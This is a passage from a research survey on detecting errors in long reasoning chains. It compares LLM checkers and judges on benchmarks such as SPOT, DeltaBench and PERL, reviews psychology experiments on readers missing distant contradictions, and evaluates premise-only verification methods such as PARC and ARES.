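In DeltaBench, models trained to reason at length, such as o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, were no better as critics than ordinary models and scored well below GPT-4 Turbo. That finding already looks dated. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, all long superseded, and in AgentProcessBench most models did better when they reasoned in writing than when they answered directly.

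### The same error with less text around it

A more direct way to measure the effect of context is to keep the error and remove the text around it. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this with research papers in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. Their benchmark, SPOT, has 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. The papers average about 12,900 tokens and 18 images. For 36 errors, the team compared a model's performance on the full paper with its performance on only the page containing the error.

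| Model | Change in precision with one page (points) | Change in recall with one page (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.7 | +13.5 |
| o3 | +3.7 | +8.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with written reasoning | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −0.4 | −0.1 |

For o3, the gain in recall is about three of the 36 errors. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained nothing, and Son and colleagues conclude that its difficulty lies in recognising errors at all. It found only 0.4% of the errors in the complete benchmark, so the longer context could hardly have lowered its recall.

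Giving the model only the single page leaves it less text to read and fewer places where the error could be. It also reveals the error's rough location, because the team chose a page they knew contained the error. The gains therefore do not show which of these advantages mattered. Precision should rise partly simply because a model with one page has fewer opportunities for false alarms.

The test also cannot measure the effect of distant dependences, because Son and colleagues left out errors that span several sections. They also excluded errors in equations and proofs, since mathematical papers rely on notation and results from elsewhere in the text. A reader could hope to recognise the remaining errors from a single page, so the comparison shows how much unneeded text gets in the way. In proof checking the problem is the opposite, because a short excerpt may leave out a premise.

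A second comparison suggests that extra material can help as well as distract. Son and colleagues removed all images from papers containing 48 errors that a reader could detect without the figures. Recall rose for most models, including GPT-4.1 (from 0.5% to 8.4%), but fell for o3 (from 34.6% to 25.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 13.7% to 6.9%). The team infers that these last two models had used the figures to understand the papers.

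One withdrawn paper in algebraic geometry has the kind of error that the single-page test excludes. While setting up a section, its authors accidentally introduced an assumption about Hodge numbers, which describe the shape of a geometric object. A later theorem held only under that assumption, but its statement did not mention it. Given a clean copy of the paper, o3 reported no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed several supposed faults but missed this one. One of those supposed faults concerned an example, and Son and colleagues suspect the model had lost track of the earlier corollary that the example illustrated.

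Models also reported false inconsistencies when they compared passages without the information that reconciled them. For example, a chemistry paper gave the best acid concentration as 0.006–0.016 M (moles per litre) but used 0.2 M acid in its procedures, and o3 called this an inconsistency. The figures are compatible because the lower range describes the final mixture and 0.2 M is the strength of the acid before mixing. The paper mentions the lower range only once and never writes out the dilution.

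All the models in these comparisons date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

### Whether visible reasoning makes a judge more lenient

A long chain might also persuade a checker. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether language models accept more answers when they can see the reasoning behind them. Despite the title, the main experiments compare visible with hidden reasoning and do not vary the length of the chain. The models judged only whether the final answer was right, not the individual steps, and gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

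The table shows some of the results for 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, a standard set. Another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers, and 23.2% of them were correct.

| Judge | Answers accepted, reasoning hidden | Answers accepted, reasoning visible | Correct verdicts, reasoning hidden | Correct verdicts, reasoning visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
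| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 93.2% | 38.6% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 63.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |

When the reasoning was visible, weak judges became more lenient and less accurate. Strong judges became stricter, which usually helped on these questions because most of the answers were wrong. But on HotpotQA, where 26.6% of the answers were correct, DeepSeek-V3.1's overall accuracy fell slightly, from 78.6% to 76.8%. It rejected about 38% of the correct answers when the reasoning was hidden and 68% when it was visible.

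Even the strong judges became more lenient when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning. Tu and colleagues think this is because its chains look plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. They also suggest that a chain can mislead a judge because everything after an early mistake is consistent with it. In one example, the question asks for the identity of the girl in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns". The chain first assigns the song to the wrong album, then builds a coherent but false story. The later steps are inherited errors in the broad sense, and a judge that checks only how well each step follows from the last has no basis for rejecting them.

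Another experiment lengthened the chains slightly by inserting four irrelevant statements of common knowledge, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Other versions used false statements instead. The table shows the share of answers that three judges accepted, in a sample where 44.8% were correct.

| Reasoning shown to the judge | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 91.0% | 48.6% | 24.4% |
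| Four true statements at the start | 61.0% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| Four true statements at the end | 86.0% | 39.2% | 1.8% |
| Four false statements at the start | 47.6% | 23.4% | 0.0% |
| Four false statements at the end | 76.2% | 36.2% | 10.0% |

The extra text made all three judges stricter, so judges do not automatically approve a longer chain. The truth of the statements had a less consistent effect than their presence. GPT-4o, for example, accepted slightly more answers with four false statements at the start than with four true ones.

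In almost every comparison, the insertions had more effect at the start of the chain than at the end, even though the start is further from the verdict, which the judge gives after reading the chain. This is some evidence against the idea that models simply neglect distant text. But an irrelevant remark is conspicuous wherever it appears, and a judge can object to it without connecting it to any later step. Overlooking "p = 2" is a different kind of failure, because that line looks normal and becomes important only when a later step ignores it.

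Newer models have replaced the judges in this study too. Letting them reason before giving a verdict might also have changed the results.

### Contradictions between documents

None of AgentProcessBench, DeltaBench, SPOT or the puzzles of Kim and colleagues separates dependency distance from total length. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) came closer to doing so in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, but the documents may disagree. The team built 1,867 sets of documents, about 37% of them without a contradiction, and asked four models whether each set contained one.

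To create contradictions between two documents, the team had a language model pick a statement from one document, negate it and write a new passage around the negation. They then inserted the passage either near the original document or far from it in the list. Both arrangements contain the same documents, so the distance between the conflicting statements changes but the total length does not. The inserted document's position in the list can also change, which a strict test would have to control for.

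This task is still easier than checking a distant premise in a proof. In one pair, one document describes Apple Remote Desktop as a Macintosh application and the other denies it in almost the same words. A checker can match the two by their shared vocabulary, but it can't match steps 31 and 58 of the completing-the-square chain that way. Whether or not performance differs between near and far placement in the document task, the result would therefore be poor evidence about unannounced dependences.

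The dataset also has contradictions that involve three documents. For example, one document might say that the Smith family always takes tropical holidays in winter, another that they ski every winter, and a third that they take only one holiday a year. No two of these documents conflict, so comparing pairs fails here too. Gokul and colleagues also reject pairwise comparison because of the computation it requires.

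The models were usually right when they reported a contradiction but missed many. Claude 3 Sonnet did best when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. The same prompt lowered Llama 3.3 70B's performance by 26%. The team also tested the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, and all four models are long out of date.

Some of the misses may be due to errors in the dataset. Two human annotators looked at 140 sets of documents that were supposed to contain a contradiction. They found one in 84 of the 100 sets where it was meant to be within one document or between two, but in only 17 of the 40 sets where it was meant to involve three. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign that the contradictions are subtle, but it may equally mean that the language model that wrote the documents often failed to produce one. In one published example, two of the three documents are identical descriptions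 of a painter, and the third says that he devotes all his time to his work. These documents are consistent as printed, so a model that correctly answered "no contradiction" would be marked wrong.

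## How human readers fare with inconsistencies that lie far apart

Psychologists have long studied how readers respond when one sentence of a text contradicts another. Some of their experiments separate the effect of the distance between the two sentences from the effect of the text's length better than most tests of models do. The experiments use stories and ordinary prose, not proofs or program code, so they apply only indirectly to checking reasoning steps. They still show that readers sometimes fail to recall the earlier statement, and sometimes recall it but accept the new sentence anyway.

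### How an earlier statement comes back to mind

In 1993, Albrecht and O'Brien had people read about a character, Mary, who was either a vegetarian or a fan of junk food. A few sentences later, Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries. People took longer to read that sentence if Mary was a vegetarian, which suggests that her diet had come back to mind. *Early Sensitivity to Discourse-Level Anomalies* (Stewart, Kidd and Haigh, 2009) describes the usual explanation, called resonance, in which each word automatically activates related information in memory, and reading slows down if the features of the two clash.

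*Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) describes a fuller model with three automatic processes. Activation brings back earlier statements or general knowledge, integration links them to the current sentence, and validation checks whether they match. The match can be superficial because it relies on shared features and may ignore how they are related. Readers move on once the text seems coherent enough, even if validation hasn't finished.

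This model may explain why step 58 of the completing-the-square chain is hard for people. If memory works the same way for proofs as for stories, reading step 58 will remind them of the similarly worded step 12 but not of step 31. Even a reader who recalls step 31 may accept step 58 if they validate it only superficially.

Researchers have disagreed about how quickly readers react to an inconsistency. Guzman and Klin found in 2000 that readers slowed down only on the line after the conflicting words. Stewart and colleagues used a finer measure, having 30 people reveal each text one word at a time. In one passage, a singer starts at the centre of the stage and, after three sentences about her song, moves to the centre of the stage. Readers slowed down on the conflicting phrase itself, and a second experiment about characters' traits had the same result. Adults can therefore react to an inconsistency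 almost at once, at least when only three sentences separate the conflicting statements.

### Moving the two sentences apart

In *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative*, Wassenburg, Beker and colleagues (2015) timed 192 Dutch children in Grades 4 and 6 as they read short stories, and varied the distance between conflicting sentences. In one story, Steve studies hard for a test and gets an F, but is then very happy and can't wait to tell his parents. The two conflicting sentences were either adjacent or separated by four neutral sentences, for example about how the teacher marked the tests. In other versions Steve gets an A, so there is no conflict.

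When the conflicting sentences were adjacent, the children slowed down for conflicts about emotions and causes, but not for conflicts about time or place. When four sentences separated them, the children slowed down only for conflicts about emotions, so they had evidently lost track of causes. Distance was not the main problem with time and place, since the children did not react to those conflicts even when the sentences were adjacent.

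The researchers use the comparison to separate two possible causes of failure. If a reader reacts to a nearby conflict but not to a distant one, the earlier statement was probably no longer available. If the reader reacts to neither, the reader more likely had trouble comparing the statements. Putting step 31 next to step 58 and repeating the check is the same test. Wassenburg and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by van der Schoot and colleagues, in which good readers in Grades 5 and 6 slowed down for both near and distant conflicts, while poor readers slowed down only for near ones. The poor readers could compare two statements but had either not stored the earlier one properly or failed to retrieve it.

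Each experiment compares only two distances, so these results don't establish a rule for how accuracy falls with distance. The type of information also matters. The adults in the stage experiment reacted to a conflict about place across three sentences, but the children did not react to one even between adjacent sentences. Reading time is an indirect measure, and a person may slow down without being able to say that anything is wrong.

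### Slowing down without noticing

A person labelling reasoning steps has to notice an inconsistency and report it. In *Text validation*, Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023) first confirmed that readers slowed down at inconsistent sentences. When they then asked people to judge whether such sentences were consistent with the text, people missed almost half of the inconsistencies.

Frick and Schüler used the same task, which closely resembles step labelling. Readers saw a story one sentence at a time and judged whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. In one of the 20 stories, Henry and Arthur watch some men play cards in a park. After a background passage of about 70 words on other matters, Arthur wants to go back to the chess game. The 180 readers in the first experiment flagged 57% of such inconsistent sentences and wrongly flagged about 4% of the corresponding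 sentences in consistent stories.

Forgetting explains only some of these misses. After all 20 stories, readers answered a question about each critical fact, such as which game the men had played. For the inconsistent stories without pictures, only 22% of the answers left out the earlier fact. The rest included it, alone or together with the later one. Readers had missed 44% of the conflicts in these stories, so in at least half of the missed cases they could still pick out the earlier fact at the end of the session. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since there were only four options. But it seems clear that a reader can remember a fact, read a sentence that contradicts it, and not connect the two.

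Adding an illustration of the earlier fact made no difference to how often readers noticed the conflict. In two other experiments, the earlier fact appeared only in a picture (the text just said "game"), and readers missed even more conflicts. This could matter for proofs in which a diagram fixes an assumption that the text never states, although a story illustration is a poor model of a geometric figure.

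A third experiment by Singer and colleagues suggests a remedy. When they turned the critical sentences into explicit questions, people did about as well on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones. In the park story, this would mean asking whether the men had been playing chess, so that the reader no longer has to realise unprompted that the game needs checking.

People can also notice something odd and reason it away. *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports an experiment in which many readers missed contradictions in brief paragraphs. On a later recall test, those who missed them often remembered only one of the two statements or neither, or explained the contradiction away. The paper proposes that these readers trusted their overall interpretation of the text, or their prior beliefs, too much. Someone checking a proof of a theorem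 they know to be true may make the same mistake.

### Adjacent sentences in a longer text

Factors other than distance also make conflicts harder to find. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) always put the conflict between the last two sentences of a text and varied how much text came before them. Their 94 psychology students read texts about subjects such as the Black Death and political media. Half read only the final paragraph, and the other half read two introductory paragraphs first. The students knew that there might be contradictions and had to search for them, write down the sentence numbers and explain the conflict. They worked at their own pace and could reread the text freely.

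The researchers also varied how the last sentence presented the conflict. In one text, the second-to-last sentence reports that polls show frequent, unexplained changes in people's party affiliation and choice of candidate. One version of the last sentence explains "this stability in the opinions of the electorate", as if the text had already mentioned stability. The other version concludes that people's confusion is "thus stabilizing political opinions", which presents the stability as new information. The table shows how many contradictions the students found.

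| Length of text | Last sentence refers back | Last sentence presents the point as new |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 42 of 47 | 32 of 47 |
| Three paragraphs | 30 of 47 | 18 of 47 |

Overall, students found 79% of the contradictions in the short texts and 51% in the long ones, although the same two sentences were side by side in both. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers of a longer text can connect the last sentence to more ideas, so they are less likely to connect it to the one it contradicts. Reading more may also have tired the students or made them less careful. Either way, a drop in accuracy on longer chains of reasoning does not show that people have forgotten distant steps.

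The effect of wording supports the distinction between announced and unannounced dependences. A phrase like "this stability" prompts readers to look for an earlier mention of stability, and so to find the contradiction. When the information is presented as new, they can just add it to what they already have. The comparison is imperfect because the version with new information also put a premise and a conclusion into one sentence, but it suggests that readers will scrutinize a proof step less if it draws a new conclusion than if it refers to an earlier result.

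In 35 of the 46 cases where students missed a contradiction in the long texts, they still rated their understanding highly, at 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. A labeller's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to which labels need a second look.

Before this experiment, the team had tried a 1,600-word text on visual perception. A late passage contradicted something that earlier passages implied but never stated, so the conflict is more like the one at step 58. In the second of two small studies, 95% of readers were confident that they understood the contradictory passage, and none said in interviews that they had noticed the conflict and kept quiet. However, nobody had told these readers to look for contradictions, and only about half had been confident about the middle passage, so many may never have drawn the inference.

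### Reading a model's explanation

People who read the output of language models also have to judge text that usually sounds fluent and was not produced by another person's reasoning. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with an answer and explanation from GPT-5, and asked them to judge whether the response was correct. In seven of the responses, the researchers had changed the final conclusion and left the reasoning before it unchanged. The table gives the estimated share of correct judgements, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

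| Response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusion | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| Correct conclusion | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

Friedman and colleagues conclude that medium-length explanations may work best because they give readers enough to engage with without overwhelming them. The evidence for this is weak. The seven wrong responses were divided among three lengths, so each figure in the top row is based on only two or three questions on average. A medium-length response may have done well because its question was easier. The statistical model allows for differences between questions, but with so few questions it cannot reliably separate a question's difficulty from the length of its response. The confidence intervals for wrong responses also overlap.

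The study is even less informative about distant dependences, because the responses had only 42 to 150 words and the planted error was always in the conclusion, right below the reasoning it contradicted. Some participants noticed that the steps seemed fine but the answer switched at the end. It is more worrying that people accepted most of the wrong conclusions in the short and long groups, even though the text that contradicted them was so close.

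More reading time may help people flag errors without necessarily improving their judgment. In the dissertation *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, Flores Cruz (2026) presented people with AI-generated passages at 100, 300 or 600 words per minute. People flagged more of the inconsistencies at 100 words per minute than at 600, but they were also more willing to report an inconsistency in general, and their ability to tell inconsistent passages from consistent ones did not change. In a separate experiment, it made no significant difference whether people thought a human or an AI had written the text. In exploratory analyses, people with better reading comprehension and working memory detected more errors.

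### Omissions

All these experiments planted a statement that conflicts with another. An omission, such as a missing case in a proof, leaves the reader with nothing to compare. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested omissions alongside other faults, using pictures and short texts about moral situations. A model reasoned its way to a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The team altered some of these chains of reasoning by removing an important premise or inference, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail found in neither the picture nor the text (a "hallucination").

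Each of 800 online workers read one chain and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They also rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system. Six models that can process images then looked for the same errors.

| Fault in the chain | People who reported an error | Models' detection rates | People who missed the error and still relied on the chain |
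|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% | 13.0% |

The last column counts people who gave a rating of at least 5 out of 7 for agreement or trust. People reported an error in 15.5% of the chains that had none, so omissions raised the rate of reports by about 24 percentage points and contradictions by more than 50. Even the 39.4% for omissions may overstate how often people noticed them, since people only had to say that there was an error and might have had a different one in mind.

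Some of the readers who "missed" an omission may have been reasonable. Ordinary explanations leave out whatever seems obvious, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that people may have filled in the missing premise themselves. Mathematicians do the same with routine algebra. A step labeller has to decide which gaps a reader can safely fill, and a question about "a factual or logical error" does little to help.

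The wording of the prompt strongly affected how many omissions the models caught. They caught 31% when asked generally to find errors and 79% when the prompt described the types of error, and with both prompts they wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains. When asked specifically about omissions, they caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound chains. Asking repeatedly helped much less. In five attempts at each of 50 chains with an omission, the models caught only 42% of the omissions at least once, whereas they caught every contradiction on every attempt. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their successors may do better.

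This agrees with the experiment in which Singer and colleagues replaced sentences with questions. For both people and models, much of the difficulty is realising what to check. But the two results concern different kinds of error, and Park and colleagues did not test whether a more specific question would help their human readers.

People also reported errors less often in chains with confident wording such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" (40.5% of chains) than in those with cautious wording such as "might" and "perhaps" (50.4%). These figures include chains without errors, but the drop was largest for omissions. Similar phrases are common in mathematical writing, and "clearly" often appears where a premise is missing.

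### People who label reasoning steps

Labellers work under better conditions than most of these readers. They can usually look back, they have training, they may have a reference solution, and they expect errors. In the first experiment by Frick and Schüler, only about 3% of the sentences a person read were inconsistent, whereas labellers marked 42% of the steps in Hard2Verify as wrong. People who rarely meet an error may become less ready to report one. But mathematical conflicts are often harder to see than a card game that turns into chess.

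None of these experiments had people label the steps of a reasoning chain while the dependency distance varied. Frick and Schüler used the most similar task, and Wassenburg and colleagues used the most similar manipulation. A direct test could give labellers the two padded versions of the completing-the-square chain, which differ only in dependency distance. Distance might have no effect on labellers who can look back freely, or it might only slow them down, and the existing studies don't show which.

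If labellers miss distant conflicts at anything like the rates in the story experiments, the usual majority vote will not fix the problem. Suppose each of three labellers independently misses 43% of such errors. A majority would still accept about 40% of the faulty steps. Discussing every step that anyone flags would work much better, because all three labellers would miss the error only 8% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 4% per labeller, this would mean also discussing about 12% of the correct steps. In practice the misses won't be fully independent, because a conflict that is hard for one person to see is probably hard for others too. Agreement among labellers that a late step is correct is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and a process reward model trained on their labels would learn to accept the same errors.

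More specific questions might help here too. The labelling form could ask which case is open and whether the method works in that case, as well as whether step 58 is correct. Someone who has to write "p = 2" before judging the step is much more likely to see the problem. This takes longer, and people may start answering mechanically.

A mathematician who referees a paper depends less on memory, because they can spend weeks on it, keep a list of assumptions, and search the file for every use of a symbol. Searching for "p =" would find step 31 in seconds, and a column of open assumptions like the one in Suppes's proofs would make it unnecessary to remember them. But someone has to suspect that p matters before searching for it. The students in the experiment by Glenberg and colleagues had the whole text in front of them and were told to look for contradictions, yet they missed almost half of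 those in the longer texts. A referee has more reason to be careful than these students, who were taking part for course credit.

Some evidence suggests that experts also miss inconsistencies in their own work. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, GPT-5 searched 50 arXiv papers and suggested 196 inconsistencies. The researchers judged 136 of them, nearly three per paper, to be real ones that the papers' authors had missed. The authors knew their subject and had time, notes and a search function, but they were reading their own writing, which makes mistakes harder to find. The count doesn't show how many inconsistencies they had already found and removed, or how many of the remaining ones affected a conclusion.

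## Checking each step against only the statements it uses

In the experiments by Singer and colleagues, people caught more inconsistencies when a question pointed them to the fact that needed checking. A premise-only check similarly helps a step checker by showing it only the step and its premises. The checker has less to read and fewer irrelevant statements to distract it, but someone first has to work out which earlier statements the step needs.

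### Early results with ChatGPT

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, could check chains of reasoning. For each of six kinds of problem, they chose 50 valid chains and 50 that contained a mistake. When the model was given a whole chain at once, it accepted 97% of the valid chains but rejected only 7% of the flawed ones.

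The team suspected that irrelevant statements were distracting the model. They had it write solutions in a format they named Natural Program, which first lists the facts in the question as numbered statements. Each reasoning step is also numbered and cites the statements it uses, as in "#4 (by #2)". The model then checked each step separately, given only the statements that step cited, and the chain failed if any step failed.

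| What the model saw | Valid chains accepted | Flawed chains rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain at once | 97% | 7% |
| One step and all earlier statements | 66% | 48% |
| One step and its cited premises | 85% | 54% |
| One step and its cited premises, with no worked example in the prompt | 75% | 31% |

Most of the gain in catching flawed chains came with the switch to checking single steps in the new format. Hiding the statements a step doesn't use added only six points, although it also reduced false alarms, especially on problems about dates. The worked example in the prompt affected how many flawed chains were caught more than hiding statements did.

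The method failed on a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, where the model still rejected only 6% of the flawed chains. Ling and colleagues suggest this is because each step in the task depends on all the steps before it, so little can be left out of the check.

The method also depends on the model citing the right statements. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the April statement, so the check rejected the step. In another, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, her parents give her more pennies, and the question asks how many pennies she has now. The model converted the quarters into 250 pennies, and the check missed the mistake. The rest of the question suggests that "pennies" means coins, but the step cited only the statement about what Melanie had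 at the start.

### Finding the premises of a finished chain

Most chains don't cite their premises, so Mukherjee and colleagues find them after the chain is complete. They call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. In their notation, the premises Pᵢ of a step sᵢ satisfy

F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1, and F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ,

where F is 1 if the given statements are enough to verify the step and 0 if they are not. The method has three stages:

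1. A language model names the premises of every step.
2. A model looks for mathematical errors in each step on its own, and then judges whether the step is consistent with its premises.
3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passed both checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program labels it an inherited error. Steps that build on an inherited error get the same label.

If a checker rejected step 58 in the completing-the-square chain, it would not need to judge step 59 correctly, because the program would find the link from step 59 to step 58 and label step 59 without the checker's help.

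In the first stage, the model can either read everything up to a step and list all of that step's premises in one answer, or consider each earlier step separately and decide whether it is a premise. The second method needs 1,770 queries for a chain of 60 steps, and it worked less well. On correct solutions to grade-school problems (GSM8K), it lowered GPT-4o's precision from 89% to 75%, because the model often selected steps that mattered only indirectly, through some other step. Recall rose to 99% on those solutions but fell from 95% to 79% on solutions with planted errors.

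For their tests, the team built PERL, a dataset of 607 solutions to problems from four mathematics collections. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions. About a third had the right answer, another third had a wrong one, and the rest were correct solutions into which GPT-4o had inserted an error. OpenAI's o1-preview then labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked about 10% of the labels and disagreed with 4 of 71 on premises and 5 of 71 on errors.

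The table shows how well four models found the premises when each listed them all in one answer. Recall is the share of the labelled premises that a model found, and precision is the share of its selections that were labelled premises.

| Model | Recall, GSM8K | Recall, MATH | Precision, GSM8K | Precision, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.6% | 96.8% | 81.3% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.4% | 88.6% | 84.1% | 72.6% |
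| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 89.8% | 85.9% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.3% | 72.5% | 57.7% |

The three larger models had recall above 90% on all four collections, except that GPT-4o and Qwen fell just short on MATH. Recall matters more than precision here because a missing premise can make the step impossible to verify, while an unnecessary one only adds some reading.

### What the premise-only check found

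The next table compares a full-context check with the complete PARC method on GSM8K solutions that reached a wrong answer. It gives the share of each kind of step that the model labelled correctly.

| Kind of step | GPT-4o, full context | GPT-4o, premises | Llama 3.1 70B, full context | Llama 3.1 70B, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| New error | 48% | 55% | 61% | 75% |
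| Inherited error | 13% | 45% | 12% | 58% |

The improvement on inherited errors is the largest, but it is the weakest evidence that hiding text helps. In the full-context check, the model had to recognise for itself that a step inherited an error. In PARC, the program in the third stage is guaranteed to find inherited errors if the earlier stages have found the original mistake and the links from it to later steps. A fairer test would add the same program to a full-context check.

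The smaller improvement on new errors is better evidence, because no program supplies those labels. But PARC checks each step twice, once for mathematics and once for logic, while the full-context check assigns each step one of four labels. A step that has to pass two checks is more likely to fail one, regardless of how much context the checker is given.

This also helps explain why the method rejects more correct steps. On MATH solutions with the right answer, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% and GPT-4o's from 99% to 92%. False alarms are especially harmful in PARC because if the check wrongly rejects step 12, the program marks every later step that depends on it as an inherited error.

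When Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the models' premises with those from o1-preview, the results hardly changed. Missing premises were therefore not the main difficulty in these solutions, but the solutions were short and simple. The chains in the dataset average 7.3 steps, with about 1.5 premises per step, and the longest dependency path in each averages 6.0 steps. Most steps must depend largely on the step just before them, so the test provides little evidence about premises 27 or 54 steps back. All the models tested date from 2024.

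### Removing claims that have failed

A checker can also leave out earlier claims because they are unreliable, whether or not they are relevant. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, do this with a method called ARES. A model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the given facts support the first step. ARES then keeps that step with a probability equal to its rating, so a step rated 0.8 stays in view 80% of the time. The model rates the second step against whatever remains, and so on to the end of the chain. The whole process runs N times, and the score of step k is its average rating,

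τ̂ₖ = (1/N) · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N),

where rᵢ is its rating in run i.

Suppose step 58 is rated 0.2, and step 59 is rated 0.9 when step 58 is shown and 0.1 when it is not. The expected score of step 59 is then 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.26, so doubt about step 58 lowers the score of step 59 without anyone having to find the link between them.

The "guarantees" in the paper's title concern the number of runs. For a chain with m steps to check, every score is within ε of the value that infinitely many runs would give, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

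N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε and δ both 0.1, the formula gives 265 runs for ten steps and 355 for sixty. The program reuses answers to repeated questions, so it needed only 3% to 31% of the ratings the formula implies. The guarantee covers only error from the random choice of which steps to keep. If the model wrongly rates step 58 at 0.9 every time, more runs won't correct the score.

To test long chains, the team created logic puzzles with rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG". They removed one rule that the chain uses, which makes the step that relies on it and all later steps unsound. The table shows GPT-4o mini's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for sound and unsound steps. The last column is calculated for a hypothetical checker that rejects the step with the missing rule and accepts every other step, assuming that step is in the middle of the chain.

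| Steps | ARES | Each step judged with all earlier claims | Whole chain judged at once | Only the new error caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

ARES clearly does best, and You and colleagues conclude that other methods break down on long chains. But the full-context check in the third column scores almost the same as the imaginary checker. It probably found most of the missing rules even in long chains and then accepted the later steps, which do follow from the ones before them. It does this in one of the paper's examples. Its score falls because longer chains have more inherited errors, all of which count as wrong in these puzzles. The results therefore show that ARES carries errors forward well, but they aren't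 evidence that the full-context check loses track of distant statements.

On less artificial material, ARES had little or no advantage. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, it scored 0.71 on DeltaBench, compared with 0.70 for a check given all earlier claims. On PRMBench, a set of mathematics solutions, the scores were 0.64 and 0.60, but judging the whole chain at once also scored 0.64. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ARES was no better than the full-context check on either set. You et al. point out that errors spread less in these datasets, and that the labels do not always mark the steps they spread to.

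ARES also has no obvious way to handle a case assumption. "Suppose p = 2" does not follow from anything earlier in the chain, so a strict model would give it a low rating and ARES would usually drop it. A user could add the case assumptions to the given facts instead, but then ARES would check every step with both "p is odd" and "p = 2" as premises.

### When a premise is missing

Checking a step against only its premises requires a complete list of them. If an extractor finds each premise with probability 0.95, independently, it finds all three premises of a step with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. About 14 in 100 such lists would then be missing at least one premise, which is eight or nine lists on average in a chain of sixty steps.

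The omissions are unlikely to be independent, and they may affect the steps that most need checking. If 95% of premises were announced, an extractor that found all of those and none of the others would still have a recall of 95%. The recall figures for PERL could also leave out such omissions, because a premise that o1-preview overlooked does not count as missing.

In the completing-the-square chain, an extractor could easily return step 12 and omit step 31 (p = 2). To include step 31, it has to read the chain up to step 58 and recognise that the value of p matters for completing the square, by which point it has almost found the error. A premise-only check therefore still requires a search through the chain, but moves it to the earlier stage of selecting premises. This may help, since asking what a step depends on is more specific than asking whether it is correct.

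The formal definition of a premise doesn't help the extractor much either. If F means that the statements show the step to be correct, a wrong step has no premises. If it means that they determine whether the step is correct, the extractor has to find the error in step 58 before it can identify step 31 as a premise.

A checker can accept a wrong step if it sees an earlier result without the assumption it was proved under. Otherwise, a strict checker given fewer premises should accept fewer steps, since extra assumptions never invalidate a valid derivation. Step 12 was proved for odd p, but its text says only that x² + x + 1 can be written as a square plus a constant modulo p, and step 58 would follow from that. If the extractor returned "step 12, for odd p" instead, a strict checker could object that nothing shows p to be odd, even without seeing step 31. Definitions need similar care. A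 checker that doesn't see that log means the logarithm to base 2 will read a later step about log x as a different claim.

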